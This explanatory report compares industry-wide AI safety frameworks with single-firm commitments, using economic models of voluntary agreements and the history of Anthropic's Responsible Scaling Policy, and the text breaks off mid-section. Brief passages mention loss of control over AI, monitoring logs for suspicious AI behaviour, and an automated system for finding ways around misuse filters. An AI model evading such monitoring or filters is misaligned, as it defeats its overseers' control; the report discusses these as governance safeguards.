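# Industry-wide safety frameworks and single-firm commitments compared

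## What separates an industry safety framework from a single firm's commitment?

A single-firm commitment is a safety promise that one company writes, interprets and can change by itself. An industry framework is a safety code, standard or set of rules that several competing firms adopt together, whoever drafted it. Firms in chemicals, nuclear power, clothing and car-making have tried one or both, as have frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many company announcements fall somewhere between the two.

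The AI industry has examples of both. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the developer Anthropic states which model capabilities it would consider dangerous and what it will do about them. Google and OpenAI have similar documents, and these documents are usually called safety frameworks. All three firms have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text of July 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. Independent experts prepared the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Commission, the EU's executive, has confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance. Twenty-one firms have signed it, including Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

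Developers of the most advanced models who sign the code still need policies of their own, because its first safety commitment requires each of them to write a safety framework. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, treats the companies' existing policies and the framework the code requires as the same thing under different names.

### Five tests

An industry safety framework and a single firm's commitment can differ in who writes the text, whom it covers, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and how a firm changes the text or leaves.

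An industry framework differs from a single firm's commitment in who writes it. A developer drafts its own policy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, mainly criticizes voluntary commitments because the laboratories define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and interpret the results. For the EU code, independent chairs ran working groups and published successive drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes workshops for developers and member states, with more planned for civil society and for businesses that build on the models. Competitors can also write an industry framework without outside drafters, as long as no single firm controls the text.

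A firm's own policy covers only that firm, while an industry framework covers the firms that sign or join it. Meta declined to sign the EU code of practice (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), so it has no obligations under the code, although the AI Act still applies to it. A firm can also sign only part of a framework, as Elon Musk's company xAI did when it signed the code's chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

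Under a single-firm commitment, the developer decides how much access, information and time outside evaluators get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe developers relying more and more on these evaluators to test models for dangerous capabilities, though the evaluators often get limited access and information and little time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* therefore somewhat overstates the problem when it finds that companies report on themselves and nobody outside verifies the reports. By contrast, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must show the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of finalising it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). They must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, according to the text quoted in AI Frontiers' *How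 the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

A company that breaks its own safety policy faces whatever its customers, staff and critics choose to do, plus any general law that applies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, is backed by the AI Act. The Commission monitors whether signatories keep to the code, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, require access to models or order recalls. It took a lenient approach at first, promising in its *General FAQ* to treat signatories that had not implemented everything immediately as acting in good faith.

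Anthropic can revise its own policy at any time, but no signatory can change the code alone. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, and each signatory then decides whether to sign the updated version. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

The last of the five, who can change the text, matters most in deciding which form a promise takes. A promise that one company can rewrite by itself is a single-firm commitment, even if that company pays for a rigorous outside audit. The promise is shared if no company can rewrite it alone because competitors have adopted the same text, even if nobody ever checks compliance. Checking and penalties determine how much a promise is worth, and both can be strong or weak in either form.

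### The forms in between

In a joint pledge, several firms sign the same text, but each carries it out and judges its own compliance. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one at the White House on 29 September 2026. They agreed to have internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The firms left common standards to later meetings. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called the deal "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

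An outside organization can write a joint pledge for companies to sign. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others accepted in December 2026. Some pledges also have an expiry condition. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies said they intended their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

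A trade-association code goes further by making adherence a condition of membership. The American Chemistry Council, for example, requires its members to take part in its Responsible Care programme. Expulsion is usually the heaviest penalty such a body can impose, and its severity depends on how much membership is worth to the firm.

A consensus standard is a written specification that a committee of interested parties has agreed on, detailed enough for someone to check whether a firm meets it. Certification is an outside body's finding that a firm or product meets the standard. Any firm may apply the standard without being a member of an organization, and the penalty for falling short is losing the certificate.

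A self-regulatory organisation is a body run or funded by an industry that sets rules for its members and can discipline them. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers and can fine or expel them. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea of an AI version to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

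The AI companies' planned body only partly resembles FINRA. US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. The AI companies planned their body without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported. As of late September 2026, they had not set out its enforcement powers. If it could not discipline its members, it would be closer to a trade association with good technical staff.

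In co-regulation, industry writes or applies rules that a public authority approves, oversees or enforces. The EU code is an example. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act relies unusually heavily on standards and codes that industry helps to shape, backed by public enforcement, and that developers keep significant discretion in interpreting their obligations.

| Form | Who writes it | Whom it covers | Who checks | On a breach | Change and exit |
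|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-firm commitment | The firm | The firm | The firm, or testers it invites | Bad publicity, general law | The firm rewrites it at will |
| Joint pledge | Signatories, a government or an outside drafter | Signatories | Each signatory, for itself | Mostly bad publicity | New text needs new agreement; any firm can walk away |
| Trade-association code | The association | Members | Members, the association or hired auditors | Warning or expulsion | The association amends it; a member can resign |
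| Consensus standard with certification | A committee of interested parties | Any firm that applies it | An accredited auditor | Loss of the certificate | The committee revises it; a firm can let its certificate lapse |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation | Members, or a whole trade if law compels joining | The organisation's examiners | Fines, suspension, expulsion | The organisation amends it; leaving may mean leaving the trade |
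| Co-regulation | Industry or experts, with public approval | Signatories, or every firm under the law | A public authority, often with auditors | Legal penalties | The authority has a say in changes; legal duties survive exit |

These are typical cases, and real arrangements often straddle two rows.

### Three hard cases

Safety policies that several firms publish without any agreement between them are single-firm commitments, even if they are nearly identical. AI developers' policies have come fairly close to that. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds the same components recurring across companies: tests for severe risks, information security, safeguards on deployment and some means of accountability. If one company deleted a paragraph from its policy, it would break no agreement with the others, and their policies would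 stay as they were. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that competitors would then have a market incentive to weaken theirs too, and nothing in a set of parallel policies prevents them from doing so.

A joint pledge may require only that each signatory write its own policy. The commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 came close to this, though the companies also undertook not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not mitigate, as Hemmadi (2024) reported in *AI safety institutes form network*. Anyone can check which signatories have published a policy, but each firm decides what its policy contains. One company can set a higher threshold for intolerable risk than another, and both will have kept the pledge.

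Each signatory to the EU code also writes its own framework, but this differs from a single firm's commitment mainly because the code fixes much of the content. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. They must build in safety margins and review the framework at least once a year. By default, they must address four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory still proposes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code remains partly a single-firm commitment on that point.

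The third case is a rule set by a dominant buyer, which is best classed as one firm's rule with industry-wide reach. A retailer might be so large that when it refuses to buy from factories without sprinklers, every factory in the trade installs them. Its inspectors check compliance, and the penalty is a lost contract, which may be harsher than anything a trade association could impose. The rule has the coverage and enforcement of a strong industry framework, but the retailer alone wrote it and can drop it without asking anyone. The factories have each accepted the retailer's terms without agreeing anything among themselves. The rule becomes an industry framework once rival buyers adopt the same text and give up the power to change it alone, roughly as competing card networks have done with the payment-card security standard they maintain together.

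### How a standard comes about

A consensus standard usually starts with a proposal to a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or one of its national members. If enough members support the proposal, a committee takes it on. Its experts come largely from companies, with some from government, universities and consumer groups. They write a draft, circulate it and try to resolve objections. Consensus means that no important party sustains its opposition on a substantial point, so it doesn't require unanimity. At ISO, national members then vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO publishes the result and reviews it at least every five years.

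Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it, and ISO does not certify firms. A firm that wants a certificate hires an auditor, who compares its records and practices with the standard clause by clause, lists the failures and issues the certificate once the firm has dealt with them. Because the firm pays the auditor, the auditor may be too lenient. The usual remedy is accreditation, in which another body, often a national one, checks that the auditor is competent and impartial.

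All this works only if the text is specific enough to audit, and the EU code often is not. It calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice, so two honest auditors could disagree about the same arrangement. Charnock and colleagues propose a taxonomy of types of access, the kind of groundwork a committee needs before it can turn a principle into a clause. The gap is wider for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, existing standards do not yet reflect their particular features.

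### Why outsiders want something they can compare

Regulators, insurers and vendors have to judge many firms in limited time, and policies that each company wrote in its own terms are hard to compare. AI Frontiers criticizes several developers for releasing no safety framework and for omitting safety evaluations from many of the summary documents they publish with new models.

The AI Office expects developers that stay outside the code to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance through a gap analysis that compares those measures with the code's. The code is therefore, in effect, a benchmark even for firms that reject it. The Office also warns that these firms may receive more requests for information and for access to models, because it will understand less about what they do.

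Insurers ideally price a customer's risk from records of past losses, but Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that AI changes too fast for such records to stay useful. They advise insurers to ask which standards a customer has passed an audit against, and want advisory bodies to develop detailed standards for AI agents and accreditation programmes for auditors. A company's own safety policy is of some use to an underwriter, but it doesn't provide a common scale for ranking applicants.

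Vendors, which supply products or services to other businesses or to governments, need to compare their suppliers, and their customers need to compare them. A software company that builds on someone else's AI model has to choose between developers, and the code helps by giving it a right to standard documentation, normally within 14 days of asking. The company also has to satisfy its own customers, each of which may send a different security questionnaire. A certificate that they all recognise can replace much of that work, whereas each customer has to assess a vendor's own promise from scratch.

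## Why might firms do together what none will do alone?

A safeguard often protects competitors as well as the firm that pays for it, because customers, insurers and regulators may turn against a whole industry after a bad accident at one firm. But the firm that pays bears the full cost and gets only part of the benefit, so it may reject a safeguard whose benefit to the whole industry exceeds its cost.

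### Five firms and one safeguard

Suppose five firms can each spend $4 million on a safeguard. Each safeguard is worth $2 million to every firm, including the buyer, because an accident at any firm hurts all five. A firm that acts alone spends $4 million and gets back $2 million, so it loses $2 million. If all five act, each spends $4 million and gets back $10 million, so it gains $6 million.

Each firm would do better still by free-riding, which means benefiting from other firms' safety efforts without bearing the cost. If the other four acted and it did not, it would get 8 from their safeguards and spend nothing. The temptation is the same however many others act, because a firm's own safeguard always costs it 4 and returns 2. If each of the five firms decides alone, none will buy a safeguard, so they will gain nothing.

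| Firms that act | Gain of each firm that acts | Gain of each firm that does not | Gain of the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | – | 30 |

An agreement with a penalty can solve this. A firm that defects while four others act gets 8 instead of 6, so a penalty above 2 makes defection unprofitable. More generally, if there are n firms and a safeguard costs c and brings each firm a benefit of b, the problem arises whenever c is more than b but less than n times b, and the penalty has to exceed c − b. This is the penalty a firm expects, so if auditors catch only half of defectors, the fine in the example has to be above 4.

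A single-firm commitment is fragile under these assumptions, because a firm that promises to install the safeguard whatever its rivals do is promising to lose 2. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that a safeguard is worth no more to the firm that buys it than to any other firm. If it were worth 5 to the firm that buys it and 2 to each of the others, all five firms would install it without any agreement.

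### A coalition of three

An agreement can survive without penalties if only some of the firms join. If three of the five form a coalition, each member gains 2 and each outsider gains 6, so every member would rather be an outsider. A member that left would get 4 if the other two carried on. But those two would only break even, so any extra expense, such as an annual audit, would give them a reason to stop. A member that expects them to stop will stay, because leaving would get it 0 instead of 2.

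Larger coalitions lack this protection. If one of four members leaves, the other three still gain 2 each and have reason to continue, so the leaver gets 6 instead of 4. A coalition of five therefore shrinks to four and then to three. An outsider will not join the three, because its gain would drop from 6 to 4. The industry's total gain is then 18 out of a possible 30.

Even a coalition of three may not form. If no firm is acting, the first to act loses 2, and each firm would rather be one of the two outsiders than one of the three members, so all five may wait. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that someone has to enforce even a voluntary agreement. If enforcement cost each member 2.5, a coalition of three would lose money, and only a coalition of four or five would gain. The agreement would be harder to start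 but would have fewer free-riders once it existed.

### When one firm's accident hurts the others

This arithmetic assumes that one firm's accident hurts its competitors. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the American nuclear industry's safety body said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Barnett and King quote the remark in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) and collect similar cases. For example, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than the recalling company's.

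Barnett and King's explanation is that firms in an industry share a reputation. People place trust in the industry as a whole, and one firm's accident can damage that trust for all of them. Outsiders usually can't tell careful firms from careless ones, and sometimes governments can't either. The United States charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which of them had contributed to the dumps.

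Barnett and King tested the idea on 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. For each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone, they measured how far other firms' share prices departed from their expected path over the next five days. The period included the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 3,000 people, and the launch of the industry's Responsible Care programme in 1989. The average accident lowered the share price of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% before Bhopal, by about 1.1% between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, and by almost nothing afterwards.

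The programme seems to have worked in an unexpected way. Accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry than before, but members were no better protected than outsiders when another firm had an accident. Earlier studies had found that members did not cut pollution faster than other firms, so Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked by reassuring people through plant tours, advance warnings and quick explanations. If they are right, shared reputation gives an industry a reason to communicate better, but only sometimes to become safer.

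Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the 0.3% figure must rest on only a handful of accidents. Barnett and King did not observe the reassurance itself, and they take no position on whether losses this small drove firms to create the programme. They add that firms feared much larger accidents, which seems a likelier motive.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sees the same problem in frontier AI, where an accident comparable to Three Mile Island could damage every developer's reputation. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, adds that safety research has high upfront costs and that much of its benefit goes to competitors. Developers are also racing for market share. In the five-firm example, this means a firm that stops to install a safeguard may lose customers as well as money.

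### A label that only members can use

If a programme benefits members and outsiders alike, it is not obvious why any firm joins. Barnett and King leave the question open, but mention one suggestion, that large chemical companies can press their suppliers to take part because chemical companies are each other's best customers.

Prakash and Potoski offered a more general answer in a 2006 book that treats voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. A club good is something a group can keep from outsiders and one member can use without leaving less for the rest, like an uncrowded golf course. A programme's label is a club good because only members may display it and one firm's use of it doesn't stop other members from using it. They assume that some customers, lenders and regulators would reward safer firms if they could recognise them.

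Suppose the five firms create a label worth 3 to each member. A firm that installs the safeguard now spends 4 and gets 2 from the safeguard and 3 from the label, so it gains 1 even if no other firm acts. Any label worth more than 2 has the same effect as a penalty above 2, provided firms without the safeguard cannot keep the label. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, list three ways to enforce this condition: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions.

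A firm could also advertise its own safety record, but Potoski and Prakash argue that outsiders may not believe it, because they often can't observe what the firm does and the firm can go back on its word. A programme's rules are usually harder to change than one company's policy, and the members share the cost of making the label known. But a programme's sponsors can also go back on their word, by quietly weakening the standard once the label has a good name or tightening it once members have invested too much to leave.

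Sponsors must also choose between a strict standard and a long list of members. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe this tension as inherent in all clubs. A strict standard makes the label mean more but deters firms that would not earn back the cost. The label becomes more familiar as more firms join, but if every firm carries it, it no longer distinguishes the good ones. Some programmes award several grades, as the American green-building scheme LEED does with its silver, gold and platinum certificates.

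An industry that runs its own club tends to make these choices in its own favour. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) model this formally in *Green Clubs*. Each member's profit is f(θ) − αθ − c(n), where θ is the strictness of the standard, f(θ) is the extra price customers will pay for it, α is the cost of each additional unit of strictness, and c(n) is a member's share of the cost of running a club with n members. As the club grows, that share falls at first because more firms split the fixed costs, then rises once the club becomes unwieldy.

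The industry maximises the average member's profit. It tightens the standard until another unit would cost more than customers will pay for it, and admits members until c(n) reaches its lowest point. It does not count the benefit to the public. The resulting club is always smaller than would be best for society, and its standard is too weak whenever the public benefits from the safeguard. The club must also be able to turn firms away, which competition law may forbid. If it can't, newcomers join until no profit remains, and the founders have no reason to set it up.

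Van 't Veld and Kotchen find that an industry club can do better than a government programme open to everyone if most of the benefit goes to paying customers, but does worse if most of it goes to the public. Protection against a catastrophe mostly benefits the public, since nearly all the people it protects have bought nothing from the firm.

### Signing under threat of a law

Firms may also sign an agreement to avoid the risk of a law that would cost them more. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator bargaining with a polluter, or with an industry's representative, over how much pollution to cut. Both sides know that a law may follow if the talks fail. Suppose the law would cost the firm 10 and has a 50% chance of passing. The firm expects to lose 5 by refusing, so it will accept any agreement that costs less. If the chance of a law rises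 to 80%, it will accept any agreement that costs less than 8.

A companion paper by the same economists, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), showed that with a single firm there is always some agreement that suits both sides. The more likely a law is, the larger the agreed cut generally is. With several firms, however, free-riding can make an agreement less likely, because each firm hopes that the others will do enough to prevent the law.

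Dawson and Segerson (2003) showed in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that an agreement can succeed despite free-riders. In their example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. Cutting emissions by x units costs a firm x², so cutting two units costs 4 and cutting four costs 16. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16 and threatens to tax both firms 4 per unit emitted if they miss the target. Under the tax, each firm would spend 4 to cut two units and pay 32 in tax on the remaining eight, leaving it with 64.

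If both firms join a voluntary agreement, each cuts two units and earns 96. If only one joins, it has to cut all four units and earns 84, while the other cuts nothing and earns 100. The full agreement is therefore unstable, because either firm can raise its profit from 96 to 100 by leaving. An agreement with one member is stable, because if that firm also left, the tax would reduce its profit from 84 to 64.

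Dawson and Segerson prove that this pattern holds for any number of identical firms. The only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members still do better than they would under the tax, like the three firms out of five. An agreement with conspicuous free-riders can therefore still achieve the whole reduction in pollution, but at a higher total cost, 16 instead of 8 in the example, because too few firms do the work.

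The type of threat also matters. A tax hurts firms so much that a few of them will do everyone's share to avoid it. If, instead of a tax, the regulator threatened to order each firm to make its own share of the cut, only an agreement that all the firms joined would be stable. Firms would gain little from it, since it would cost each of them as much as the order.

This model fits pollution better than accidents. One factory can cut its emissions further to make up for another's, but a firm that guards its own plant twice as carefully can't make up for a careless rival. Where each firm can cause a disaster by itself, free-riders are still dangerous even when an agreement succeeds.

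### The most reluctant firm

Critics often say that industry frameworks sink to the lowest common denominator. If every firm has to consent, the framework can require no more than the least willing firm will accept. For example, if the five firms would agree to spend up to 6, 5, 4, 4 and 1, a unanimous framework can require each to spend only 1.

Manzini and Mariotti (2003) reached a similar conclusion about several firms negotiating with a regulator in *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*. They found that the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome, and they call this the "toughest firm principle". A firm that minds a breakdown in talks less than the others can hold out longer.

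The other four firms could go ahead without the holdout and agree on 4. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI went ahead despite Meta's refusal because no company had a veto. But the holdout would then be the firm that spends least on safety, and it could use the savings to undercut the others.

A low common standard can still be worth having. Without an agreement, the firm willing to spend 1 might have spent nothing. If the code sets only a minimum, the firm willing to spend 6 can still do so. If most of the danger comes from the worst firm, raising the minimum from 0 to 1 may prevent more accidents than raising the best firm's spending from 5 to 6. The case for a low standard is weaker if outsiders treat the code as sufficient and stop asking the better firms for more.

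### Who joins a code without penalties

If a code has no penalties, the firms with the worst records may be the keenest to join, which economists call adverse selection. These firms need the respectability that a label provides, which adds little for a firm that already has a good name.

Suppose an industry safety code gives its members a label worth 3 to a bad performer and 1 to a good one. Meeting the code would cost the bad performer 5 but the good one only 0.5, since it already does most of what the code requires. With strict audits, the good firm joins and the bad one stays away. Without them, the bad firm joins, changes nothing and gains 3. Outsiders eventually notice, and the label loses value for everyone. Once it is worth less than 0.5 to the good firm, that firm leaves, and only bad performers still carry the label.

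It is hard to establish how often this happens. Barnett and King found that members of the American chemical association tended to be in lines of business with more toxic emissions. That fits adverse selection, but it also fits shared reputation, since those firms had the most to lose from the next accident. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) cites research showing that some participants in voluntary agreements achieved substantial results while others cooperated only symbolically. Most of the agreements had no explicit way to punish firms that cooperated only symbolically, and some had no way to identify them.

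A code attracts good performers when membership is a believable sign that a firm performs well. According to Barnett and King, joining has to be too expensive for poor performers and worthwhile for good ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, has to check compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms. Boycotts and purchasing decisions do this well, unlike a tax or rule that falls on the whole industry.

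With proper certification, selection can work in the opposite direction. In a model by González (2011), a regulator who can't tell clean firms from dirty ones taxes them all alike, and a clean firm can pay for certification to get a rebate. For example, three firms might have pollution levels of 2, 6 and 10, with a tax equal to the average level of the firms that have not certified and a certificate that costs 1. The cleanest firm certifies first, because its tax falls from 6 to 2. The average of the other two is now 8, so the middle firm certifies as well, and the regulator knows that the remaining firm is the dirtiest. González warns that such a scheme can still be bad overall, because each firm considers only its own interests when deciding whether to join.

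### Promises that depend on rivals

A firm can also guard against free-riders by making its promise conditional. Suppose each of the five firms promises to install the safeguard if the other four make the same promise. If all five sign, each gains 6. If one refuses, nobody installs anything, so the refuser gets 0 instead of the 8 it would have gained by free-riding. Signing can't leave a firm worse off, and no penalty is needed as long as the firms keep their word. De Vries (2011), in *On Coordination of Abatement*, shows that firms can similarly divide pollution cuts efficiently by offering cuts in exchange for cuts by others.

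The AI industry has a one-sided version of this, the competitor-contingent commitment, which applies only if rivals behave in a stated way. Anthropic has made some of these commitments. A conditional promise by one firm protects that firm from being undercut, but it doesn't solve the five-firm problem unless the rivals make matching promises. It can make matters worse if every firm is waiting for another to meet the condition.

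Requiring all five signatures also gives the most reluctant firm a veto. The others can lower the threshold to four, but then one firm can free-ride again.

The bigger difficulty is that each firm has to see what its rivals do after signing. If it can't, a firm that cheats collects 8 while the others believe they are all collecting 6, and every firm can work this out in advance. Firms may also mistakenly suspect rivals that are complying. Suppose all five firms comply, and each judges any given rival correctly nine times out of ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that one firm judges all four rivals correctly is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and the chance that all five firms do so is about 12%. If firms withdraw whenever they suspect a rival, the agreement will probably collapse even though nobody has broken it.

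Slow detection has a similar effect. Suppose the costs and benefits recur every year and each firm values next year's money at half of this year's, as a firm racing for market share might. Permanent cooperation is worth 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, which adds up to 12. A firm that cheats gets only 8 if everyone stops cooperating after one year. If its rivals take three years to notice, it gets 8 + 4 + 2, or 14, which is more than it would get by cooperating.

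An industry body could therefore be useful even if it never fines anyone, because its auditors can tell each firm what the others have done. This is still difficult in AI, where outside evaluators have limited access, as Charnock and colleagues describe, and rivals see even less.

### The case for acting alone

A firm that acts alone doesn't have to wait for others and can change its own policy in weeks. Even after Bhopal, the worst industrial accident on record, the chemical industry took almost five years to reach the first elements of Responsible Care. A single firm can also aim higher than a joint text would, since a firm willing to spend 6 can do so whatever the most reluctant firm thinks.

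A firm that acts alone can also find out what works. Suppose that each of five firms gains 2 from every safeguard installed, whichever firm installs it. The first firm pays 4 for its safeguard, but its experience cuts the cost for the others to 1.5. Each of them then gains by following, even without an agreement, because its own safeguard brings it 2. Once all five have installed the safeguard, the first firm has gained 10 for its 4, a net gain of 6. If it can foresee this, it has good reason to go first. Its example may also show customers and regulators that the safeguard is practical, which makes it harder for competitors to call it impossible.

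Early on, nobody may know which safeguard is best. Five firms that try different methods will learn more than five firms following a code that settled on one method too soon. This argument is strong for a young technology but weaker once the firms know what works and are only avoiding the expense.

The spillovers that make pioneering useful also discourage it. The followers in this example gain 8.5 each, more than the pioneer, so every firm would prefer that another firm go first. Trout expects AI developers to do too little safety research for this kind of reason. When one firm takes the lead, others may also do less. Under an industry-wide target like the one in Dawson and Segerson's model, if one firm meets the target by itself, its rivals don't need to do anything.

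Whether others follow depends on how much the pioneer lowers their cost. If the cost falls only from 4 to 3, each follower would still lose 1 by copying. The pioneer would then bear its loss of 2 until the firms reached an agreement.

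## What have AI companies promised individually, and have the promises held?

Anthropic was the first AI developer to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company has since revised it eight times, including five times in 2026. Because it has been running the longest, it offers the most evidence of what happens when a developer's safety promises become hard to keep.

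### The if-then promise

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed certain levels of dangerous capability. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need better filters against misuse and better protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about more capable models.

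Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public promise to hold back potentially catastrophic models until the company could keep the risk acceptable.

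Anthropic kept some of its promises, narrowly missed a few and dropped others before they came due. The table draws on the company's review of its first year, published on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), and on the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Early promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Anthropic finished one round three days late, then lengthened the interval to six months |
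| Leave a safety margin in the tests, big enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale | Anthropic did not design its tests in one area to do this, then dropped the fixed margin |
| Define the next level's tests by the time a model reaches the current level | Anthropic dropped this in March 2025 |
| Apply ASL-3 safeguards when a model needs them | Anthropic did so in May 2025, having narrowed the security standard that month to leave out sophisticated insiders |
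| Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready | Anthropic replaced this in February 2026, before reaching the higher levels |

The misses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. It also had reasons for relaxing the rules. For instance, testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It excluded sophisticated insiders because it thought the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is learning or lowering its standards, especially when it changes a rule in the same month as the deadline.

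The promise affected what Anthropic built. Anthropic (2026) reports that, to meet ASL-3, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company considers this the policy's main internal success because staff had to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work, search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, test its models' alignment systematically and fund ambitious security research. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even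 a state-backed team could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that even its own chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic promises to pursue its own plan but writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

The rewrite also introduced published safety goals and a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports meeting one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons filters, and the goal was for it to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug-bounty programme combined.

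Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is the free-riding problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic also argues that some high-level safeguards may be impossible for one firm to achieve alone. RAND, a research institute, considers its own top security standard currently unattainable and thinks meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Finally, Anthropic says the thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were out before the trials finished.

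These reasons support different conclusions. If the thresholds are too vague to make one firm pause, they are too vague to make a whole industry pause, so the remedy is better measurement. The free-riding argument favours joint action, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none will pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post on the day of its release. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer promise. He also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work.

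Karnofsky is right that the old policy had an escape clause. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. This is hard to reconcile with version 3.4, where Anthropic describes the previous policy as applying regardless of what other developers did.

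Critics saw the change as a retreat. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* magazine that he found it understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The timing also counts against Anthropic, since it withdrew its promise to pause before any model had reached the levels where pausing would have set the company back most. That gives rivals little reason to rely on its next promise. But if Anthropic was never going to pause alone, it was better to admit this early, while governments and other companies could still plan around it.

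### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay in Appendix A of the policy, which lists three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only when "highly capable" models exist, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

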